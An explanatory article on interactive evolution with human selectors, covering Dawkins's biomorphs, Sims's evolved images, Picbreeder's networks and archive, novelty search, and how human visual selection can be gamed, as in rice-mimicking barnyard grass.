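# Interactive evolution with human selectors as an alternative to written objectives

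## Evolution in which a person chooses the parents

Interactive evolution is a method of computer search in which a program proposes variants of a design and a person picks the ones that will have offspring. It belongs to evolutionary computation, a family of techniques modelled on natural selection. Most evolutionary programs score their candidates with a formula, and interactive evolution differs only in having a person judge them by looking or listening. The best-documented case is Picbreeder, a website where, from 2007, visitors bred images from one another's published images. Chatbot developers rely on a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's outputs and a model of their preferences is then used to train the system.

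### The loop and the written objective

Every evolutionary program repeats the same cycle on a population of candidates. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) describes this cycle with two terms from biology. The genotype is the stored description of a candidate, perhaps a list of numbers or an equation. The phenotype is what the description produces, such as a drawing of a plant. Selection acts on the phenotypes, and the program then copies the selected candidates' genotypes with changes.

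Some of the changes are mutations. When Sims bred plants from lists of numbers, he scaled each number to lie between 0 and 1 and found it useful to give each one about a 20 percent chance of changing by a random amount of up to 0.4. Other changes come from crossover, which mixes two parents. The program copies numbers in order from one parent and switches now and then to the other, so neighbouring numbers stay together more often than distant ones. The children become the new population, and the cycle starts again.

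A written objective, a formula or program that gives each candidate a score, usually determines which candidates breed. It is called a fitness function in evolutionary computation and a reward function in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. The biologist Richard Dawkins gave a well-known toy example in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). His program started with a random string of 28 characters, made mutated copies, and kept whichever copy most resembled the line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". Three runs reached the line in 43, 64 and 41 generations. There are roughly 27²⁸ strings of that length, so blind guessing would have taken far longer than the age of the universe.

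The weasel program works because its author could write down exactly what he wanted. Often nobody can, and then a candidate may score well on the formula without being what its author wanted, which is called specification gaming. Suppose a programmer who wants pictures of faces scores each picture by how closely its left half mirrors its right. A blank grey square gets full marks, so the search can satisfy the formula without producing a face.

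A written objective can also fall short when nobody games it. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, describes a robot built to arm-wrestle people and feel like a human opponent. In the first stage, a learning program earned credit whenever the robot pushed the person's arm back. This produced 20,000 control rules for winning, which Takagi's group reduced to eight. But a robot can win and still feel like a mechanical lever, and only the person gripping its hand can tell. The designers had no formula for feeling human and treated winning as a first step from the outset. In the last stage, the person's judgement replaces the score, and evolution adjusts the eight rules until the robot feels right.

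### Breeding by eye

Dawkins had a different complaint about his weasel program. It had a distant target, which natural evolution does not have. He therefore wrote a second program that drew pictures, which he called biomorphs, and let the user choose the parent.

A biomorph's genotype is nine whole numbers. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) give the full drawing rule in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*. Eight of the numbers fix the directions and lengths of eight arrows, arranged to make the finished figure left-right symmetric. The ninth sets the number of rounds of branching. The program draws a vertical arrow as a trunk, and from its tip draws the two arrows on either side of the trunk in the list. It then does the same at each new tip, multiplying the arrows' lengths by a smaller number each round. Four rounds give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 lines. A mutation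 adds or subtracts 1 from one of the nine numbers, so any biomorph has 18 possible children.

The screen showed a parent surrounded by its mutant offspring, fourteen of them according to an editor's correction to Dawkins (2015), in *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*. Clicking on one made it the next parent. *The Blind Watchmaker* describes the test of success as now being "the ability to appeal to human whim". A person could breed consistently for, say, a likeness to a weeping willow, but Dawkins found that the human selector was more often "capricious and opportunistic". He had expected trees, and was surprised at how quickly the shapes stopped looking like them in one lineage that began as a single dot and ran for 29 generations. Other shapes resembled insects and flowers.

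The person can choose only among the shapes that mutation produces, and mutation does not produce all shapes equally often. Martin and colleagues generated all 46,118,408 biomorph genotypes within a fixed range of gene values and found that some shapes were many orders of magnitude more likely to appear than others, with a strong bias towards simple ones. In their simulations of natural selection, a common, moderately fit shape could take over a population before a rarer, fitter one appeared. The simulations used fixed fitness values instead of a human selector, but someone breeding biomorphs faces the same bias. Dawkins himself had trouble recreating an insect shape that he had bred before.

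Nine numbers could also describe only a limited range of forms. Dawkins later raised the count to sixteen, adding genes for repeated body segments and more kinds of symmetry, which made new forms such as butterflies possible. He had to program each of those genes by hand.

Sims wanted a genotype that could develop beyond what its author had planned, so he represented his pictures as equations. Each equation takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, X and Y, and returns a colour. The equation "X" gives a plain horizontal gradient, and "absolute value of X" makes that gradient symmetrical. Mutation can swap one function for another (absolute value for cosine, say), wrap an expression inside a new function, copy one part of an equation over another, or remove a layer. Because the equations can lengthen, the space of possible pictures has no fixed size. Sims made mutations slightly more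 likely to shorten an equation than to lengthen it, so growth depended on someone liking the result.

In practice, his system worked much like most of those that followed. It displayed 20 to 40 candidates at a time, where an ordinary genetic algorithm might hold 100 to 1,000, and the user picked one or two parents. Plants took 5 to 20 generations to become acceptable, and interesting pictures often took at least 10 to 40. The program still applied a small written objective in the background, estimating how long each equation would take to draw and discarding the slow ones before the user saw them. Users didn't need to understand why an equation made the picture it did, and they mostly gave up trying. *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993) brought the method to museum visitors, who stood in front of the displays to pick the pictures that would breed.

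Bullock (2006), in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, points out that ordinary creative work involves both making things and judging them, whereas Dawkins's method leaves the making to random change and only the judging to the artist. It is therefore fair to ask how much of the art belongs to the artist. Bullock compares the method to breeding plants and livestock, and the comparison seems apt.

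### What the method was for

In 2001 Takagi surveyed this work and defined interactive evolutionary computation, in the narrow sense, as evolutionary computation that optimises a system using a person's subjective evaluations as the fitness values. In a broader sense the term covers any evolutionary program with an interactive interface, but nearly all the work in the survey fits the narrow definition. The person may rate each candidate on a scale with several levels, or with only two, chosen and not chosen. Takagi calls the two-level case simulated breeding or user selection. Biomorphs, Sims's pictures and Picbreeder all work this way.

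Takagi describes the process as a search in two spaces. The program searches a space of parameters, such as the settings of a filter or the coefficients of an equation. The person has a target in a psychological space and judges how far each output is from it. Those judgements drift from one minute to the next, though Takagi cites simulations in which evolutionary search tolerated drift of a realistic size. The search also only has to reach the right area, because outputs that the person cannot tell apart count as equally good.

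The tasks in the survey resist formulas for quite different reasons.

- *Hearing aids.* Nobody can hear what another person hears. Conventional fitting measures a patient's hearing with pure tones or bands of noise and then compensates for the losses. In interactive fitting, the wearer listens to real speech or music through candidate settings and judges them. Takagi reports higher satisfaction and better intelligibility than with conventional fitting.
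- *Suspects' faces.* Police montage systems ask a witness to pick out eyes, a nose and a mouth from a stock of photographs. Witnesses rarely remember a face in pieces. An evolutionary version shows whole faces and lets the witness respond to the overall likeness.
- *Music.* GenJam, a program that breeds jazz melodies, has the listener tap a key for good or bad while the tune plays, so that each measure gets its own verdict.
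- *Pictures.* Graphic art and animation made up the largest group of papers. The trouble here is taste itself, which varies between people and which few could put into numbers.

Takagi contrasts interactive evolution with what he calls the analytical approach, in which engineers model a person's preferences and then optimise against the model. He thought a perfect model of one person's taste was very hard to build. Interactive evolution does not need one because it treats the person as a black box and uses their judgements directly. However, fatigue usually ends a session within 10 or 20 generations.

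These cases rest on the assumption that people recognise a good result more easily than they can produce or describe one. Dorin (2013), in *Aesthetic Selection and the Stochastic Basis of Art*, defends it by ranking creative tasks by difficulty, from spotting a face in a pebble to drawing an imagined scene on a blank wall, and argues that interactive evolution requires only the easiest ones. He admits that the ranking is anecdotal. One experiment in Takagi's survey gives it some support. People adjusted three lights around a computer-generated figure to create a given impression, either by hand or by breeding the settings. Breeding significantly helped people with little or no experience, but not experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and how to get it.

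Takagi's account assumes that the selector has a target. That is plainly right for a suspect's face or a hearing aid, but it fits the pictures less well. Sims noted that a user can work towards a goal or follow whatever looks interesting without one, and Dawkins's capricious breeder mostly did the latter. No written objective selects without a target, and most of the interest in Picbreeder comes from people doing so.

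### Pictures from small networks

Picbreeder generates its images with compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), a successor to Sims's equations. A CPPN is a small network of simple functions that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Stanley proposed CPPNs in 2006 in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*. He wanted to produce the regularities of living bodies, such as matching left and right sides or rows of similar segments, without simulating an embryo's growth.

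*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes the version of the network used on the website. Its inputs are a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre of the image. Each node inside the network multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections, adds the results, and applies one function to the sum: sine, cosine, a Gaussian (the bell curve), a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), or the identity, which changes nothing. The network's three outputs give the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The designers preferred these to red, green and blue because they let the outline of an image evolve separately from its colour.

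The choice of functions strongly affects what a network draws. A Gaussian returns the same value for x and −x, so it produces symmetry, while a sine wave produces repetition. A network that combines a repeating signal with one that does not repeat, such as d, draws a row of motifs that differ slightly from one another, as fingers do.

A small invented network shows the arithmetic. Let x and y run from −1 to 1, with (0, 0) at the centre of the picture. One hidden node is a Gaussian that takes x with a weight of 2 and returns

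g = e^(−(2x)²)

which equals 1 on the vertical centre line and falls towards 0 at the sides. The brightness output is a sine node that takes g with weight 2, y with weight 3 and d with weight −1:

output = sin(2g + 3y − d)

At the pixel (0.5, 0.2), g is 0.37 and d is 0.54. The sum is 0.74 + 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.80, and its sine is 0.72. The programs in Stanley's experiments drew 0 as black and both 1 and −1 as white, so this pixel is light grey. Its mirror image at (−0.5, 0.2) gets the same value, because neither g nor d depends on the sign of x. At (0, −0.5) the sum is 2 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the pixel is black. At (0.5, −0.5) the sum is about −1.47 and its sine is −0.995, so the pixel is almost white. Over the whole grid, the network draws a dark band that runs from side to side and sags in the middle, with a smaller dark cup above it. Because the formula gives a value at every point, the same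 network can draw the picture at any resolution.

Such networks evolve through NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen had designed for networks that control robots and other agents. NEAT starts with small networks, and mutations add nodes and connections over the generations. In the original algorithm, the starting networks had no hidden nodes; the image programs that Stanley used began with one or two. Because two parents may have different structures, crossover needs a way to match their parts. NEAT numbers each new piece of structure when it first appears, children inherit the numbers, and crossover lines up the pieces whose numbers match. The original algorithm also sorts networks into species that compete mainly among themselves, which gives a new structure time to improve before it competes with the whole population.

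If mutations gave the network above a cosine node that took x with a large weight and fed the brightness output, the sagging band would gain ripples and stay symmetrical. Stanley saw similar elaboration in a lineage that he bred to look like a spaceship. The first recognisable ship had 4 hidden functions and 17 connections. Its last descendant had 9 hidden functions and 38 connections, and had gained tail fins and a cockpit while keeping its nose, wings and tail. He was breeding deliberately to see whether regular features would persist, so the ships show what a patient selector can reach with CPPNs but give little evidence of what a casual one would find.

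The encoding produces some structure even when no person selects. A program that colours every pixel at random will practically always produce static. Secretan and colleagues compared such images with the output of CPPNs that had evolved for about as many generations as Picbreeder's own images, but with parents chosen at random instead of by a person. These CPPNs drew patterns with visible structure, though the patterns did not look like anything familiar.

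## What theory says about selection by taste

Writers on interactive evolution often describe it as search without an objective. Whether they are right depends on what counts as an objective, and the answer affects which failures of written objectives a human selector is likely to avoid.

### Whether taste is an objective

In Takagi's account, the user judges outputs against a target in mind, so the search has an objective even though nobody has written it down. More than one design may fit that target. Takagi gives the example of looking for the next Toyota Camry, where several different cars could give the same impression as earlier models.

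Kenneth Stanley, whose group built Picbreeder, and his colleague Joel Lehman look at the whole website instead of one user. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they say that only the users' varied preferences drive the site overall. Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), grant that a user may arrive with an aim. But another user, who may have a different aim or none, can branch from the result by starting a new session from the published image.

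These accounts are compatible because Takagi describes one person in one session, while Stanley and Lehman describe a community over years. The harder case is a single user who has no target and picks whatever appeals. Each choice still ranks some candidates on the screen above others, and in principle someone could write that ranking down as a score.

Lehman and Stanley met much the same objection to novelty search, their algorithm that rewards candidates for differing from earlier ones. Critics said novelty was just another objective. They replied that an objective, as their field uses the word, describes an area of the search space to reach. Novelty favours no area, and what counts as novel changes with every discovery. This reply partly applies to taste, because someone who has just seen forty faces may well want something else. It applies less well to a lasting preference, such as a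 liking for symmetry, which does favour an area.

A target fixes where a search should end, while a criterion only ranks the candidates at hand. Selection by taste always has a criterion but only sometimes a target. Stanley and Lehman's argument is about targets, but a criterion is enough to make gaming possible, so selection by taste can be gamed even when it has no target.

### The argument of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*

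Stanley and Lehman make their case to general readers in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), a short book that grew out of Picbreeder. They argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious result, meaning the candidates that lead to it, usually do not resemble it. For example, engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio long before anyone put them in a computer. In the slides of *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley describes how he arrived at a picture of a car in a similar way. He had branched from another user's alien face because he wanted more alien faces, and then the eyes moved down and became wheels.

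People remember such cases because the resemblance is missing, so the cases are weak evidence of how often it is missing. The spaceships that Stanley deliberately bred kept their noses, wings and tails throughout the lineage. The claim is more plausible for the first appearance of a kind of thing than for its later improvement. Stanley and Lehman largely accept this limit. They write that "objectives are well and good when they are sufficiently modest", in a passage that the mathematician Reuben Hersh quotes in his review, *Novelty Wins, "Straight Toward Objective" Loses!* (2015).

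If the stepping stones do not look like the target, scoring candidates by their closeness to the target will eliminate them, a failure called deception. The standard illustration is a simulated robot in a maze, scored by its straight-line distance from the exit when its time runs out. Where a dead end lies close to the exit, robots that drive into it score better than robots that set off on the long way round, so evolution keeps favouring the dead end. In the harder of the two mazes that Lehman and Stanley first tried, this score produced a solution in only 3 of 40 runs.

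A commenter on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a short forum post, objects that a good heuristic would also solve the maze. Distance measured along the corridors would work, but measuring it requires a map. Woolley and Stanley argue more generally that writing an effective fitness function is much like knowing the stepping stones beforehand. This seems a fair answer to the objection when nobody has a map.

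Lehman and Stanley's definition of deception is a bigger weakness. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. Calling ambitious objectives deceptive is then almost the same as saying that hard problems are hard. The maze is better evidence because it shows exactly how the score favours the wrong robots.

Since nobody can recognise the right stepping stones in advance, Stanley and Lehman propose to collect candidates for some other merit. Novelty search does this with a measure of how thinly explored a region is. The program keeps an archive of past behaviours and gives a new candidate x the score

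ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is simply the place where it stops. A robot that stops where many others have stopped scores close to zero, whether or not it is near the exit.

Novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs. It also evolved gaits for a simulated two-legged robot that travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the score was distance travelled. Lehman and Stanley then generated 360 random mazes and ran each method ten times on each. Novelty search solved significantly more of them than either the distance score or random selection. However, every method did worse as the mazes became harder. None reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route exceeded 80 steps, so novelty search is not a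 dependable way to reach a particular distant goal either.

Novelty search also needs someone to decide what counts as different. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* points out that this decision takes prior knowledge of the task. In a maze, stopping place is a convenient measure because a solution is itself a stopping place. If pictures were compared pixel by pixel, every new image of static would count as novel, and the archive could fill up with static. Doncieux and colleagues (2019), in *Novelty Search*, argue that in the long run the algorithm behaves like uniform random search, which is enough to find the exit of a small maze but not much help in a space where nearly everything is junk. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) acknowledges that novelty search becomes lost in an unrestricted domain, and adds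 a human guide.

Taste can supply what novelty lacks, because a person can pass over static without defining it. Hersh makes a related point about research, that a result has to be important as well as new to be interesting. A blogger's essay on the book, kingcnut's *Review Essay* (2026), describes Stanley and Lehman moving towards interestingness as the better guide, and treats interestingness as another word for taste. The argument now relies on human judgement, so the robot experiments, which had no human judges, support it only indirectly.

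The book's boldest claim is its conclusion that the greatest achievements become less likely once people make them objectives, and that the best route to them is to have no objective at all. kingcnut raises the obvious counterexample, the moon landings, and answers it on the book's behalf. By the 1960s NASA could break much of the task into engineering problems, but nobody could in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a cannon. The answer is reasonable, but it makes it easy to call an objective modest after it succeeds and ambitious after it fails.

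In his 2015 review of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the evolutionary biologist Harold de Vladar similarly complained that the thesis is hard to argue against, because every achievement has stepping stones of some kind. He also found it exaggerated, with conclusions about schools and science drawn from a toy model. Still, he thought Stanley and Lehman were largely right. He had tried to breed a flower on Picbreeder, ignoring anything else that caught his eye, and gave up after more than two hundred clicks. That is only one attempt, but other users who arrived with a specific picture in mind were often frustrated too.

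Later work weakens the claim that direct search cannot reach such pictures. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to reproduce known Picbreeder images. Evolution towards a single target fails, but it does better when the program also preserves a varied collection of good candidates. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce the error, works well if someone fixes the network's layout in advance. The failure is therefore partly due to the search method, not only the objective. Stanley and Lehman can still reply that Picbreeder's users had already found the pictures used as targets. Gradient descent can copy a picture of a skull once somebody supplies it, but somebody must first think a skull is worth looking for.

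### Deception and misspecification

An objective is misspecified when its formula does not describe what its author wants. The symmetry score that gave full marks to a blank grey square had this fault. Replacing it with a perfect measure of likeness to one particular face would fix the fault, and nothing could game the new formula. The new objective would still be deceptive, however, and the search may fail because the ancestors of that face might look like crescents or dishes, which the formula would reject.

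A more accurate formula fixes misspecification but can make deception worse. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better image-matching formula would penalise the necessary stepping stones more severely, because they do not look like the target. Dropping the target removes the penalty on ancestors that do not resemble it, but something still has to choose among the candidates, and it may choose on features that do not matter.

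*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* treats both failures as faults of objectives, and its readers tend to do the same. According to de Vladar, it criticises policies that improve an indicator while the underlying problem gets worse, which is misspecification. It also describes trying to breed intelligent bacteria by giving them an IQ test. That is mainly deception, because early steps towards intelligence wouldn't raise the score, however well the test measures the end result. The essay by kingcnut likewise groups the maze with Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. But in the maze, a robot at the exit gets the highest score, as the experimenters wanted, and evolution fails to produce a robot that reaches it.

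Picbreeder's record is mainly evidence about deception, a failure that comes from having a target. If its users found skulls and cars because nobody was steering towards them, the site avoided that failure. This would not settle whether candidates could still get clicks for the wrong reasons.

### What a selector can be gamed on

Gaming occurs when a selector chooses a candidate for features that do not serve what the selector wants. It requires no intention, since candidates with those features leave more offspring. A formula can be gamed through whatever it measures badly, and a person through whatever attracts attention but has no value, perhaps a bright colour or a strong outline.

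A small model shows how much this can lower the true worth of the selected candidate. Fifteen candidates appear on a screen, as they did on Picbreeder. Each has a true worth, Q, and an eye-catchingness, E. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and at first they are independent. The selector scores each candidate on some mixture of Q and E and picks the one with the highest score.

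The largest of fifteen standard normal numbers averages 1.74, so a selector who judged worth perfectly would pick a winner with an expected Q of 1.74. For any other score, the winner's expected Q is 1.74 times the correlation between Q and the score. If the score is Q + E, the correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the expected Q is 1.23.

| What the selector chooses on | Winner's expected Q | Winner's expected E |
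|---|---|---|
| Q alone | 1.74 | 0 |
| Q + E | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Q + E + random noise (standard deviation 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q + 2E | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Q + 2E, when Q and E have a correlation of −0.6 | −0.22 | 1.51 |

In the last case, the covariance of Q with the score is 1 + 2 × (−0.6) = −0.2. The score's variance is 1 + 4 + 4 × (−0.6) = 2.6, so its standard deviation is 1.61. The correlation is −0.2/1.61 = −0.12, which gives an expected Q of −0.22. Choosing at random would give 0, so this selector does worse than chance.

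Worth and appeal might conflict in this way if a hearing-aid setting that sounds strikingly crisp in a short trial makes it harder to follow speech over a whole day. If the selector gives E a weight of w and E's correlation with Q is r, expected worth falls when 1 + wr is negative. At a weight of 2, that happens when the correlation is below −0.5.

A tired selector may click carelessly, which adds noise, or rely more on whatever stands out, which raises the weight on E. Noise reduces the expected gains in both worth and eye-catchingness, but no amount of it can turn an expected gain in worth into a loss. A heavier weight on E can, because it trades worth for eye-catchingness. The simulations that Takagi cites, in which evolutionary search tolerated fluctuating ratings, appear to concern noise. Laboratory studies can measure which of the two effects fatigue has on people.

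### From one choice to many generations

A single choice matters only if the offspring inherit something from it. Plant and animal breeders estimate how much they inherit with the breeder's equation,

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. Heritability, h², is the share of that advantage that offspring inherit on average, and R is the resulting change in the population. If h² is 0.5, a parent with a Q of 1.23 has offspring that average about 0.61 above the previous generation.

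Small differences in how people choose therefore accumulate over generations. Suppose mutation restores the same spread of candidates every generation and heritability is 0.5. Ten generations of noisy selection on Q + E then raise average worth by 5.0, while ten generations of selection on Q + 2E, with worth and appeal in conflict, lower it by 1.1.

Breeders also know this second effect as a correlated response, in which selection on one trait changes another because the same genes influence both. If the selector looks only at E, the change in Q per generation is

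R(Q) = i × h(Q) × h(E) × r × σ(Q)

Here i is the intensity of selection (1.74 for the best of fifteen), the two h terms are the square roots of the heritabilities, r is the genetic correlation between the traits, and σ(Q) is the standard deviation of Q. With heritabilities of 0.5 and a genetic correlation of −0.6, Q falls by about 0.52 per generation, although nobody selected against it. In a well-known case, dairy breeders selected cows for milk yield and fertility declined. The same can happen in a CPPN, where one node may influence the whole image. A mutation that makes a picture more striking can also spoil another part of it.

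### Weeds that came to look like rice

Rice farming offers a test of the idea outside the computer. In the 1930s the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that weeds can evolve to resemble the crops they grow among. Barnyard grass, a common weed of rice paddies, is a good candidate because farmers in Asia have long weeded by hand, pulling up whatever looked different from the rice.

Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) describes a study by Longjiang Fan's group of 328 barnyard grass samples from the Yangtze River basin. On dry farmland, the grass sprawls and has loose leaves and red or purple stem bases. In rice paddies, it grows upright like rice, with compact leaves and green stem bases, and the resemblance is closest in seedlings. Judging by the genomes, the rice-like form probably split off over a thousand years ago. It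 has less genetic diversity than the ordinary form and passed through a bottleneck, as one would expect if weeding had removed most of the ancestral population.

The differences are inherited, not just an effect of growing in a paddy. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, an account from inside the project, describes how Fan's laboratory grew more than 800 samples in the same experimental field, with three plantings of each, and repeated the trial the next year with about 250.

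In the model's terms, the farmer wants grain (Q) and judges by a rice-like appearance (E). Weeders remove losers while Picbreeder's users pick winners, but the effect on the next generation is similar. Over many generations, the surviving weeds came to look like rice but yielded none. Their appearance changed most at an early stage of growth, when weeders have to tell the seedlings apart. This happened without a formula, so human visual judgment can evidently be gamed even when no objective is written down.

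Upright growth might also help a plant in a crowded paddy however the paddy is weeded, so it is useful to compare places where nobody weeds by hand. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, makes such a comparison in Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*. Barnyard grass is a major weed in the United States, but the rice-like form never became widespread in the main rice-growing region, the southern Mississippi valley. Olsen suggests this is because farmers there rely on machines. His explanation fits but is speculative, and the two regions differ in many other ways.

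Cameras that identify weeds may again select for weeds that resemble crops. In GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*, Guy Coleman asks why algorithms would not produce mimicry if hand-weeding did. The weed ecologist Eugene Law replies that computers do not get tired or bored and should make fewer errors. They could both be right, because a camera removes the random errors, but a weed that shares the features it uses to recognise a crop will still survive.

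The weeds underwent more selection than most breeding programs will provide. Weeders worked through vast numbers of plants for centuries, whereas fatigue soon ends a session of interactive evolution. The mechanism is the same, but we can't use the weeds to estimate how much selection will achieve in a single session.

### When appearance is the product

Artworks may have no gap between worth and appearance. If someone breeds a picture to enjoy looking at it, and does enjoy it, there is no hidden trait, like grain yield, that they could have missed. In the model, Q and E become one quantity, every weighting picks the same winner, and only random error can lead to a worse choice. Pictures are therefore an unusually safe subject for selection by eye, and success with them is weak evidence about hearing aids, robots or anything else whose appearance stands in for something a person cannot see.

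Even with pictures, what a person selects can differ from what is wanted. An image that stands out among fifteen thumbnails may not be one that the same person would want on a wall for a year, and someone breeding pictures for other people may misjudge what they like. Takagi insisted that the field needed objective and quantitative evaluation even for artistic work, and on that view a selector's choice is not enough to establish that the result is good.

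### What mutation supplies

The model assumes that the fifteen candidates vary in worth. In a real program, mutation determines which candidates appear on the screen, and their supply can be as uneven as it is with biomorphs.

This unevenness matters when the selector has limited patience. If each screen shows fifteen mutants, a shape that arises in one mutant in twenty will appear on about half of all screens, while one that arises in one in a thousand will appear about once in 67 screens. Most people stop long before seeing that many. Even a selector with perfect taste and a strong preference for the rarer shape would therefore usually end up with the common one.

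Picbreeder's networks have biases of their own. Woolley and Stanley note that giving a network each pixel's distance from the centre helps it produce radial symmetry, and so appealing images. Lehman and Stanley say that the encoding has no bias towards particular classes of image, such as faces or cars, which is consistent with a bias towards symmetry. But a bias towards symmetry makes it harder to infer people's taste from the images they bred. An archive full of symmetrical pictures might mean that users like symmetry, or only that the networks tend to produce it. Separating the two explanations requires lineages with randomly chosen parents, like those that Secretan and colleagues bred for comparison.

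## What the Picbreeder archive shows

Picbreeder is one of the largest records of people breeding things without a shared target. According to the site's own history, the idea came from Jimmy Secretan, a graduate student in Stanley's group at the University of Central Florida. Other programmers had already written software for breeding pictures from NEAT networks, but users could not share a picture's genotype with each other. Secretan and four fellow students spent more than a year building a website where anyone could continue breeding from anyone else's picture. It opened to the public on August 1, 2007.

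### A session and its branches

A session begins with 15 images. The user selects one to 14 of them and presses "Evolve", which replaces all 15 with offspring of the selected images. If the user picked several parents, the program may cross their networks as well as mutate them. The user repeats this until they are satisfied or lose interest, and can then publish one image with a few tags, such as "face" or "bird". An advanced mode lets users request a new set of offspring, return to an earlier generation, change the size of the mutations with a slider, or evolve an image's colours without changing its shapes.

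Anyone can branch from a published image. The new session opens with that image's offspring instead of a random population, and the original stays on the site unchanged. Secretan and colleagues describe a landscape that took 40 generations to breed from scratch. Turning it into a different landscape took only 14 more, because the shoreline and skyline were already there.

Earlier group projects had mostly pooled their users' choices. The Living Image Project, which ran online from 2006 to 2007, showed everyone the same population and bred a new generation after every 300 votes. In 14 months, 8,346 votes produced 25 generations. Pooled votes can also cancel out. If half the voters want a face and half want a landscape, the winner may be an image that neither group much likes. On Picbreeder, one person's choice was enough to produce a generation, and two people who disagreed about an image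 could each evolve their own copy of it.

### Long histories from short sessions

By August 1, 2010, Picbreeder had received over 85,000 visits, and slightly over 500 people had registered. Users had published over 7,500 images through more than 155,000 selections, and 88.1% of the images had branched from an earlier one. The average image took 20.31 generations in its own session, or 151.16 when Secretan and colleagues included the sessions that produced its ancestors.

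Sessions were short, with a median of 11 generations. Earle and colleagues found the same median in a later dataset of 9,758 images, where 70.9% of sessions lasted 20 generations or fewer and the longest lasted 765. Takagi had given 10 to 20 generations as the usual limit for one person, so Picbreeder's users do not seem to have been unusually patient. Branching let each session start where an earlier one had stopped.

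Secretan and colleagues argue that this depth produced better pictures. The site listed an image as top-rated if it had at least three ratings from other users, averaging 3.0 or more. Only about 15 of the 763 top-rated images (1.97%) had a total history of 20 generations or fewer, so one person working alone would probably not have reached the rest.

| | All published images | Top-rated images |
|---|---|---|
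| Number of images | over 7,500 | 763 |
| Mean generations, including ancestors | 151.16 | about 151 |
| Mean number of ratings | 1.37 | 4.41 |
| Mean number of users who branched from it | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| Mean number of top-rated children | 0.09 | 0.37 |

The 1.97% is less impressive when compared with the whole site, where most images also had long histories. Secretan and colleagues give a mean of 153.92 generations for the top-rated images that took more than 20, so the mean for all 763 top-rated images is about 151, the same as for the whole site. Very short histories do seem to be rarer among the top-rated images. About 11.9% of all images started from scratch, and if some 70% of those sessions ended within 20 generations, as sessions in general did, then around 8% of all images had histories that short.

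After that early stage, further breeding seems to have added little to images' appeal. Among images with at least one rating, the correlation between average rating and cumulative generations was 0.088, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Averages based on one or two ratings are noisy, which weakens the correlation, but probably not by enough to matter here. Even if only a quarter of the variation in ratings reflected real differences in appeal, the corrected correlation would be about 0.18 (0.088/√0.25). Network size predicted ratings hardly any better, with correlations of 0.12 for the number of nodes and 0.11 for the number of connections.

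More generations give people more images to choose from, but people won't necessarily like the later ones better. Secretan and colleagues compare this with traditional art, where people still admire the Mona Lisa after five centuries of later painting.

### A small crowd

One user published over 2,500 images, about a third of the archive, and the ten users who published the most produced over half of the top-rated images. Registered users published 84.5% of the images, at an average of 26.52 each. These figures imply about 240 publishers, so roughly half of those who registered seem to have published nothing, while most visitors only looked at images.

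Collaboration was also patchier than the 88.1% might imply, because that figure includes people continuing their own images as well as those of strangers. Secretan and colleagues counted how many other people each active user had influenced through branching. The mean was 2.30 but the median was zero, so at least half of the active users published nothing that another registered user developed. Some lineages did involve many users, including one family tree with 30 contributors, many of whom returned to it repeatedly.

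Branching allows tastes to diverge, but a third of the archive records a single person's choices. Earle and colleagues describe one prolific user, "BurnedDirt", who kept returning to clean basic shapes and straight lines while others bred insects and faces. A handful of such people could make the archive look varied even if each had narrow tastes.

### The face that became a car

Stanley bred his accidental car in 2007, the year the site opened. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019), he was breeding images from an alien's face when the eyes began to look like wheels. He went on to breed a convincing sports car, and then could not stop thinking about how he had got there. He would never have chosen the face as a parent if he had wanted a car, and he needed someone else to have bred it first. When he traced the ancestry of other striking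 images, he found that nearly all of them had ancestors that looked completely different.

The car led directly to novelty search. People on Picbreeder had been choosing whatever interested them, which a program could not judge, so Stanley and Lehman used novelty as a stand-in. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) credits the algorithm's existence to the car. The US National Science Foundation had turned down Stanley's grant application for Picbreeder, saying its objective was unclear.

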